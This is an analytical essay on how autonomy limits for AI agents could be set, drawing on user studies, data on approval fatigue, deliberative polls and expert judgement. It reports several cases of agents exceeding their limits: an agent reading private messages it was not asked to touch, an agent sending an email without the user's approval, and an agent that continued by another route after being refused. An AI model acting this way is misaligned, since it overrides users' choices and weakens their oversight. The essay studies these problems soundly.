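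Some of this overreach may have been welcome, because Yan defines it by the assigned task and not by what the participant would have liked. Large majorities in every group approved the call to the airport, and many travellers might be glad of an offer of insurance. It is harder to see why 17 of the 23 rule-writers who received a prompt about their private messages let the agent read them.

### Approving what one had ruled out

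In the groups that did not write rules, what the agent did matched people's earlier answers only about three times in four. Writing rules did not improve the match. Rule-writers saw 56 overreach prompts for kinds of action that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never take. They approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. Sessions lasted about eleven minutes on average.

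A change in wording may be part of the reason. The earlier question described an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", whereas the agent's prompt only mentioned reading them. Participants may have answered differently because nothing reminded them that they hadn't asked for it. Others may have reconsidered when an unspecified "optional add-on" turned out to be $12 of insurance. Yan did not ask for reasons, so it is unclear whether participants changed their minds or were not paying attention.

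The earlier answers also help explain why "ask" was so popular. In 66 of the 140 cases, a participant had given different answers to the two questions about a category, for example by letting the agent pay a necessary fee but never buy an optional extra. No single rule could match both answers, and 53 of these cases became "ask". More specific rules might have produced firmer choices.

The study was small, and its stakes were hypothetical because the agent had no access to real money or messages. Assignment was only partly random because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. Among the participants from the original random assignment, only 16 wrote rules, and the gap between writing rules and approving every action was larger but less certain, at 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2). The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does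 not show that writing the rules caused the weaker protection.

### Matching rules to tools

In the experiment, Yan decided beforehand which rule covered each action. A real product would have to do this for unfamiliar tools, whose effects are often unclear from their technical names. Yan built a prototype in which an AI model reads a tool's name, description and input format and assigns labels such as "send" or "delete". On 100 tools not used to refine the prototype, its main label matched the human annotators' label 90 per cent of the time, and its complete set of action labels matched theirs 69 per cent of the time.

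Some of these errors would let an agent do things that the user had forbidden. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the prototype failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interventions to 7 per cent. This step could not catch mistakes that the model made confidently. Yan concludes that the prototype is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors might be rarer in ordinary use, but it did not include tools with descriptions written to mislead.

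The prototype also gives each tool a single label, regardless of how it is used. A payment tool counts as "spend" whether the agent is paying the usual electricity bill or a first invoice from an unknown sender, so a user could not set different rules for the two.

### Users with months of practice

Yan's participants supervised an agent for a few minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people with far more experience, using records from Claude Code, the company's coding product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 9 per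 cent for more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Newer users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have turned the prompts off as soon as they found the setting, without trusting the agent any more than before. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike handing over control may stop using the product long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more permissive.

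Most interruptions are not clearly about permission either. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases), and in another 17 per cent they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. A user who steps in because the code is wrong may still not notice that the agent has read a file it did not need.

Anthropic acknowledges that these patterns may not carry over to other work, since programmers can test and compare code before releasing it. Someone using a personal agent to message her sister has no equivalent test, and she can read the message before it goes out only if the agent stops to show her.

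### Approval fatigue

In August 2026 Anthropic began to change Claude Code's default from asking the user for permission to running an automated check, which allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to prompts as they accumulate. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most prompts probably concerned harmless commands that deserved approval.

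An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

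Anthropic was defending its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during longer sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Software practitioners report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that three hours before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and release it. These are self-reports,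 so the real rate of careless approval is probably higher.

When asked what they would never grant an agent, 61.7 per cent of the same practitioners named access to sensitive data, 58.9 per cent named email or other personal information, and 56.1 per cent named full administrator access to their machine. Almost all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant permission if the agent had read-only access. But a rule that lets an agent read anything would still break many of these people's own limits, because it would cover medical records as well as harmless material such as public web pages.

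### Fewer, better-placed checks

If people stop reading prompts, a developer can try to ask at more useful moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers planted errors in most runs. Participants did each kind of task in two ways, once checking only at the end and once also checking at intermediate points that a mathematical model had chosen to save time.

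With the intermediate checks, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time on average (229 seconds instead of 265), and 81 per cent of participants preferred having the checks. The checks cut task time by about 29 per cent when the agent's error came early but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Participants did not try approving every step, so the study does not show how the chosen checks compare with that approach.

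Users wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on easy ones, but they often misjudged which tasks were easy for the agent. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial, although agents frequently failed at it. Zhou and colleagues set the error rate for shopping at one step in eight, the highest of the three tasks, so under their model, shopping needed checks that these users thought unnecessary. A limit based on the users' preferences would have removed checks from the steps most likely to go wrong.

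### Objecting after the fact

Some preferences appear only after an agent has acted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and change files. After each task, they rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask for approval before acting. When the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and desire for approval averaged 4.65. For the other four tasks, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and average desire for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85.

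All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, because the students accepted the quality of the work but regretted that the agent had acted without their authorisation. Before there was a draft, one student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review in case something needed adding or removing.

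Students had the weakest wish to approve the agent's actions in the task with the highest stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit. In that task the agent only gave advice, which the student still had to act on. The email went to someone else and could not be recalled, but the study cannot show which of these mattered more. All the students were new to using an agent like this, so they might want fewer checks after a month of use.

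People also seem to mind when an agent ignores a limit they have set, even if nothing goes wrong. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 people to judge written scenarios about agents that offer help unasked. In one, a user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding language-review sessions to the calendar, but it later adds one without asking, at a time that causes no conflict. In 88.3 per cent of comparisons between two agents that produced equally good work, participants preferred the one that followed the user's wishes about approval.

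Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent departed from those wishes, and rose by 1.27 points when it returned to them. This gives a developer a reason to respect a user's stated limit even if her clicks suggest she would have approved the action. But the participants only read about approvals and did not answer any prompts themselves.

A study of household robots has the same weakness, because participants could choose control without doing the work of operating a robot. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rank four kinds of robot for various chores: fully autonomous, learning from the user's demonstrations, operated remotely by a professional, and operated remotely by the user. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly preferred the robots that act by themselves. For fetching medication or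 preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they ranked the robot they would operate themselves first and the fully autonomous one last.

The participants, all aged 18 to 34, also rated how much control they would feel they had over each robot. Their ratings fell by about two points on a five-point scale when a third party was involved, either a remote operator or the manufacturer that programmed the robot, and by about 0.9 points when the robot acted autonomously. So people who say they are uncomfortable with an autonomous agent may partly mean that they don't want its maker or a stranger to be in charge.

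### Which evidence should count

One argument for relying on observed choices is that the people making them know how much time supervision takes. The Global Dialogues respondents who wanted agents to ask before high-stakes tasks did not have to answer the resulting prompts. A user who has answered 200 prompts knows how much of her day they take up. A prompt can also show the actual recipient and amount of a payment, which she would have to imagine in a survey.

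However, users learn little about rare harms from experience. Suppose that one action in a thousand does serious damage. A user who approves 500 actions has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999^500) of seeing no damage. In that case, she will have learned how tedious the prompts are but little about the danger they guard against. If a developer then loosens her limits because she always clicks "allow", the new limits will reflect her boredom and good luck.

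Usage data also depend heavily on the developer's choices. When Anthropic made automated review the default in place of approval prompts, more actions could run without a person's approval, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The data also omit people who tried an agent and gave up, and everyone affected by an agent they don't use.

Survey answers avoid these pressures because people can respond when they are rested, have no deadline and have not become used to a default. People who don't use agents can answer too. But respondents can demand approval for every action without having to deal with the requests. Oh and colleagues held the quality of the work constant in the comparisons that produced their 88.3 per cent figure, so respecting the user's wishes involved no trade-off. The result does not show how much speed or accuracy people would give up to have their wishes respected.

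The weight given to an observed choice should depend on the conditions in which the person made it. Rejecting a plan probably takes more thought than clicking "allow" for the fiftieth time, and Claude Code users reject plans often. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and does not by itself show that a user wants a system to make the same decision for her in future. Stated preferences likewise deserve more weight if survey respondents were told how many prompts a day their answer would produce.

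If a developer always resolved conflicts in favour of users' approval clicks, limits would keep loosening, because people approve nearly everything. Asking users about the conflict would be better. Yan's session ended with a list of the actions that had run, and participants could mark each one as fine, not what they wanted, or uncertain. A product could show its user a similar list a week later, when she was no longer mid-task. Someone who had changed her mind about an action would probably still approve of it, while someone who had approved it without reading might be surprised to see it.

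### What "ask me first" settles

Under an "ask" rule, an agent needs a person's agreement before it takes a certain kind of action. The person can agree or refuse, and may have to decide when busy or tired. Yan warns that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never", although it doesn't block anything by itself. If 80 per cent of survey respondents choose "ask" for reading bank transactions, a developer cannot conclude that 80 per cent want to keep agents out of their bank records.

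People can still have good reasons for choosing "ask". In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They didn't know what the agent would try to do, and an acceptable reason to read their messages might have come up. Elsewhere, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the assigned task required.

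"Ask" is most useful when the prompt gives the user something new to judge. Before an email goes out, she can read the draft, correct it or decide not to send it. When an agent asks to read all her private messages, she may learn nothing she did not know when she wrote the rule, so she could have decided then, with more time to think.

A refusal may also restrict an agent less than the user intends. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean only that file, or may want the agent to abandon any approach that needs the password. A prompt with "allow" and "deny" buttons does not let the user specify which.

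Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules when it detects a pattern. If a user has repeatedly approved messages to her sister, the system could offer to send future ones automatically and keep asking about new recipients. Requiring her to confirm the rule partly addresses the concern that she may have approved the earlier messages out of fatigue. But the offer is another prompt, and after forty others she may accept it just to make them stop. The developer could instead offer the rule when she opens her settings, and show her which of last month's messages it would have sent without asking.

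## Asking an informed public

Survey respondents often know little about agents, and people who approve an agent's actions are often in a hurry. A deliberative poll is meant to address both problems. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask the same questions again. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the late 1980s. The second set of answers should be closer to people's considered judgements, which would be a better basis for a binding ceiling than first reactions, as long as the information was sound.

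### From the first survey to the second

Meta has run several of these polls with Stanford under the name Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one about chatbots, held over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer both surveys but not deliberate.

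Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that set out arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then discussed the proposals by video in small groups, which Meta says have eight to ten members. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, stepped in if anyone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. Each group also chose questions for panels of experts with competing views. After the weekend, participants took the survey again.

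The 1,545 people who took part were 39 per cent of those invited and about 9 per cent of those interviewed. Chang and colleagues are too confident in calling them highly representative and saying that the results generalise to each country's population. YouGov draws on panels of volunteers, and although it weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, weighting cannot correct for an unusual interest in the subject. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew Research Center had found that summer that only 18 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT.

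### What the control group can show

People's opinions can change between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made them think. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues subtract the control group's average change from the participants' average change. The table shows this difference for a proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience without telling them. People rated the proposal from 0 to 10, and a negative number means that participants' support fell relative to the control group's.

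| Country | Change among participants | Change in control group | Net effect of the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In the United States, support also fell in the control group, which did not deliberate, by more than a third as much as it fell among participants. In Germany, it fell by about half as much, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Without a control group, Meta would have attributed the whole fall to the weekend of deliberation.

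A net effect can also mislead readers who don't look at both groups. One proposal would let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person, much as a personal agent might write to a friend without saying it is an agent. The net effect in Germany was +0.45, even though participants there became very slightly less accepting, because the control group's support fell by 0.57. In Brazil the net effect was −0.73, so anyone who averaged the two countries would conclude that deliberation made little difference.

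Comparing the groups does not rule out every other explanation. The organisers sent the second survey to everyone in the control group but, among the people they had invited, only to those who attended, so they don't know how opinions changed among some 2,400 people who stayed away. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may be more willing than others to change their minds. Subtracting the control group's change corrects for different starting opinions but not for this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the control group's main purpose as demonstrating that any changes result from the event. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that the event probably caused much of the difference among the sort of people who attend. It doesn't show whether the briefings, the experts or the other participants were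 responsible.

Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 questions in each of four countries, and only 30 of the 144 net effects were statistically significant. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would have been significant by chance. The clearest pattern was that participants cared more about being informed and having control. In three of the four countries, the forum significantly raised support for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their chat history.

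Stanford's researchers argue that unchanged opinions also matter, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what the forum added. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) listed among its key findings that most people would let chatbots use past conversations if they were informed. In the United States, 67 per cent held that view before deliberating, and deliberation had no net effect. An ordinary survey would have found the same majority, although it could not have shown that the majority would remain after people heard counterarguments.

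### The forum on agents

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford, which had earlier consulted the public about chatbots, consulted 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about agents, with a control group of 1,033. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if they could not see what the agents were doing. They preferred agents that ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They also wanted to choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have it do so by default. They found it more acceptable to use an agent for help with a relationship if the other person knew.

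The forum most directly relevant to autonomy limits is the Industry-Wide Forum that Stanford ran in November 2025 with Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It involved 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the agent to get approval before finalising an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

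The approval condition is more useful than a general comfort rating because it shows which part of a task people want to keep for themselves. Most respondents to the Global Dialogues also wanted agents to ask first, so the preference for approval appears to hold after some discussion.

Neither summary reports the share of participants who accepted medical or financial uses, with or without approval, or how that share changed over the weekend. Support might have risen from 20 per cent to 40 or from 60 to 65, and those results would justify different limits. The summaries also don't report whether Americans and Indians agreed about payments. A developer could cite the forum as a reason to require approval for financial actions by default, but couldn't use it to calculate how many people would accept removing that requirement.

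The value of an approval step also depends on whether people read the prompts, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A good briefing would include evidence like this, because people who treat final approval as a reliable safeguard may be accepting more risk than they realise. Once briefed, some participants might prefer a spending cap or a delay before payment.

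Stanford has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. As of May 2026, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its AI forums, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, included no results from the new forum.

### Glasses that record, ask or wait

Meta and Stanford posed a very similar choice at another forum, held in November 2025, about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. There, 319 American participants rated three ways the glasses might decide what to record (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). They rated each proposal separately, so they could support more than one.

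| What the glasses would do | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Work out what to capture, but interrupt to ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Capture only when the wearer directs it | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

After deliberation, opposition to glasses that act alone rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. Most of the rise was matched by falls in the shares of people who had been undecided (9.4 points) or in the middle (6.4 points). Deliberation seems mainly to have helped people form a view, and few supporters seem to have changed sides, although individual moves in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals.

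Asking first was the most divisive option. As the share of people with no opinion fell from 15 to 4 per cent, support and opposition both grew, and the average rating hardly changed. When participants imagined many people wearing such glasses in ten years' time, support for asking first fell over the weekend from 46.9 to 40.5 per cent. The wording may have put some people off, since it described the glasses as interrupting "my experience". The alternative, telling the glasses to take a picture, was also easy. Having to find an invoice and tell an agent to pay it leaves the user with much more of the work. People might therefore like approval prompts much better for payments than for photographs.

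The participants' reasons also reveal exceptions that a single rating would not show. Some wanted the glasses to switch themselves on in an emergency, or to interpret a disabled wearer's surroundings without constantly asking permission. If a developer followed the main result and required a command for every capture, the glasses would be much less useful to a blind person.

Participants distinguished more sharply between settings when asked who should make the rules. After deliberating, 83.5 per cent said that wearers should decide for themselves in private settings, and 80.4 per cent said that workplaces and schools should decide on their own premises, up from 62.7 per cent before. In public places, 67.9 per cent wanted wearers to decide, although Indian participants slightly preferred government rules, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases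 Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

These changes are less certain than the ones from 2023. The control group took both surveys, but Stanford's report compares its answers with the participants' only for the survey before the event. Some of the 18-point rise in opposition might have happened without deliberation, as some of the American shift did in 2023.

### Who chooses the questions

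All three recording options deal only with the glasses and their wearer, and none gives bystanders a say. Participants raised this problem themselves, and one worried that constant recording would "disrespect other people that may not want to be captured". But they were not offered an option that addressed it, such as requiring the glasses to get a bystander's agreement before recording. Bystanders were also missing from the list of who could make the rules for public places, which offered wearers, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody.

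A company that helps choose what people discuss can influence the result even if the briefing is unbiased. According to The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr have examined projects of this kind, including who commissioned them, their purpose and remit, and their outcomes. The remit is probably the most important of these for autonomy limits. Participants in a forum on how an agent should get approval for purchases can give thoughtful answers without considering whether the company should refund mistaken purchases. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, so it influenced who would answer as well as what they would discuss.

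Companies can also choose which findings to emphasise. Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum mentions that participants were uncomfortable with agents that complete tasks without being transparent. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* instead lists as key findings that participants supported personalised agents, with transparency and user controls, and agents tailored to a culture or region. It adds that the public in these countries broadly supports a vision for personalised AI. Both accounts may be accurate, but someone setting autonomy limits would learn more from Stanford's.

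The organisers' main answer is that outsiders check the process. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions reviewed the briefings for balance and accuracy, and some of them served on the expert panels. The lab also publishes the final reports, and Meta is supporting independent researchers who will analyse the data, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The Collective Intelligence Project explains in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it joined because companies are already deploying agents and so making these decisions in practice. If the choice is between a company-run forum and no forum, refusing to take part leaves the company to decide alone.

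The results give mixed evidence of steering. Meta sells AI glasses, yet participants in its forum turned strongly against glasses that start recording on their own, which is hard to explain if the briefings were advertising. But across the forums of 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples, including from 77 to 89 per cent in Nigeria. Participants may have learned that AI was more useful than they had thought, or a pleasant weekend on an AI-moderated platform may have made them feel better about it. One in five American participants in the glasses forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although more than nine in ten thought it gave everyone a chance to take part.

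Researchers could measure how much a briefing steers opinion by randomly splitting participants into two halves and giving each half a different briefing, each approved as balanced by a separate committee. If 70 per cent of one half and 50 per cent of the other opposed letting agents make payments unsupervised, the choice of briefing would have shifted opposition by 20 percentage points. Committees can't measure this effect by vetting the briefings, because they can check that each argument is fair without knowing which one people will remember.

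In October 2025 Stanford polled people about proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions. The topics included work, healthcare, housing, consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and deploy the systems. Because the agenda came from a law, it covered who would be liable for harm, which a company might leave out. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes samples of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With only 52 people, the Colorado sample has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question, which is larger than most of the shifts in Meta's forums.

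A citizens' assembly can give its members more freedom. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. She is writing about how fast companies develop AI, but that independence would also matter if an assembly set upper limits on what commercial agents may do. An independent assembly would probably find it harder to get facts that only companies have, such as how often an agent pays the wrong person.

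### What people learn in a weekend, and how long it lasts

Participants in the glasses forum took a short test of their knowledge about AI before and after deliberating. The share who correctly described frontier AI, the most advanced systems, rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who could define hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, rose from 38 to 55 per cent. But only 13 per cent knew what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before, and fewer than half knew how AI models learn. Stanford concluded that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works.

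People can judge an autonomy limit without knowing how a model learns, but they do need to know things like how often an agent fails and who bears the loss. None of the test questions covered these. A forum on agents could ask participants before and after the briefing to estimate how often an agent makes a mistake with a payment, and publish their estimates beside their preferences.

It is also unclear how long the changes last. Meta's forums compare people's views before the event with their views after it, when the arguments are still fresh. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that more than 500 American voters who gathered in 2019 to discuss national issues still voted differently from a control group about a year later. They attribute this to greater political engagement. It doesn't show that people who decide an agent should ask before paying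 will still think so months later, particularly if they have used one every day since.

Public opinion may change even if each person's view is stable. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8 per cent before deliberation to 54.4 per cent after it. In 2025, a new American sample started at 38.2 per cent and finished at 47.2 per cent. The 11.6-point fall in the starting figure was more than twice the 4.6-point rise that deliberation produced in 2023. The technology under discussion also changed, from chatbots in Meta's 2023 forum to agents a year later. A limit based on one of these forums should therefore carry a date, and the organisers would need to hold another forum before applying that limit to an agent with new powers.

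Repeating a public deliberation is expensive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls organised face-to-face deliberation a massive undertaking and examines whether an AI moderator can make larger online events practical. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, instead has AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. These agents could join many more discussions than their users have time for, including discussions of information that a company would not make public.

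In Prabhu's study with 746 participants, most preferred taking part themselves to sending an AI agent, but they preferred agents to a simpler system in which people gave their input to a single AI model. Agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between that system and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. Agents had more influence on the final policy when their users told them to be more verbose or less cooperative, so people who were better at writing instructions could end up with more say. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. That advice matters here because a person who sends an agent to deliberate may never hear the counterarguments, which leaves her own opinion unchanged.

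### What companies have changed

Some companies have changed their products or rules after asking the public, although usually not about autonomy. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system, and researchers trained a model to follow the resulting principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from this work about respecting disability rights.

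In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible replies to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, then changed some of the rules that people disagreed with and kept others. Participants in these projects did not spend a weekend being briefed, discussing the issues in groups and questioning experts, so their answers were closer to survey responses than to considered judgements. The projects also dealt mostly with what a chatbot should say. Still, outsiders can identify the changes they led to, and OpenAI's project shows that a company can accept some public input and openly decline the rest.

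Meta credits its forums with one product change. It says a forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds played a direct role in its decision to offer creators "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection. After criticism, Meta also promised to publish more about how it acts on results, and Stanford agreed to hold calls with past participants about the findings and Meta's response. Yet Meta's pages on the 2024 and 2025 agent forums, both updated in March 2026, mention no change to an agent. For the glasses, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that product teams receive briefings on the results.

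Meta replies that its forums often address long-term questions, so public input can take time to have an effect and may influence many decisions. That is plausible, but it makes the claim of influence almost impossible to check. If Meta adds an approval step to an agent's payments next year, nobody outside the company will know whether the forum persuaded it or its lawyers had already insisted on the change. The companies could make their claims checkable by saying before the next forum which settings are open to change and what result would change them. PayPal, for instance, could commit to making its agent ask before every payment to a new recipient unless most participants, after deliberating, were willing to let it pay without asking.

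## What expert judgement can add

Expertise helps with only some of the questions that participants in a deliberative poll ask experts. An engineer who has run an agent through 10,000 test payments can tell them how often it paid the wrong company, but her tests don't show whether people should accept one wrong payment in a thousand so that they no longer have to pay bills themselves.

A rough way to tell these questions apart is to ask whether anything could prove the expert wrong. Payment records could disprove an estimated error rate. Experts could also be proved wrong about what a mistake does to people, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a human check would catch it. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?*, which is about ecology, similarly describes the experts' job as answering "questions about facts" when nobody can collect the data. But no record could disprove the view that a risk is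 worth bearing. The engineer may hold that view as a citizen, though her tests give it no extra weight.

The severity of a harm depends on both facts and values. A doctor can estimate how many days in hospital a missed prescription refill would cause, but comparing those days with the theft of a month's rent requires a value judgement. Rating scales can hide such judgements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate harms on one scale, on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If those thresholds were equivalent, a death would be worth $100,000, whereas US regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

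They also found that their experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. The first disagreement was largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. The second was largely about values, so more data would not settle it. For example, the experts disagreed about who should be liable when several companies contribute to a harm.

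### A prescription refill in Utah

Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals shows how closely facts and values can mix. The pilot began in January 2026 under a scheme that waives some laws for AI companies. An AI system called Doctronic asks patients about their medical history and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). As of July, doctors still reviewed every renewal, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

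The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as "routine". The American Medical Association objects that they "aren't routine checkboxes". Calling them routine implies two claims, the first being that a patient's condition seldom changes enough to make the old prescription wrong. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he often finds changes after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Researchers could check this claim by examining a sample of patients due for renewal. No sample can establish the second claim, that the remaining risk is small enough to accept without a doctor's approval.

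The facts are still uncertain. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The 9 per cent they disagreed with is not an injury rate, because a doctor may object to a renewal that would have done no harm. Deseret News (2026) reported a higher figure from Doctronic, 99 per cent, but it measures matches with physicians' treatment plans rather than agreement with renewal recommendations.

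Small samples also provide little evidence about rare harms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors would review the system's output for the first 250 patients. Even if they found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, because at that rate there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding none among 250 patients.

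Better figures would still leave a choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts estimated the serious injuries from every 100,000 renewal requests as follows.

| | From drugs that should have been stopped | From running out of medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each renewal | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| The AI renews alone | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Someone who wants the fewest injuries would let the AI renew prescriptions alone. Someone who thinks supplying a dangerous drug is worse than keeping a patient waiting might prefer that a doctor approve renewals, even though more people would be hurt. Doctors can improve all four estimates, but they can't tell from their training which of these people is right.

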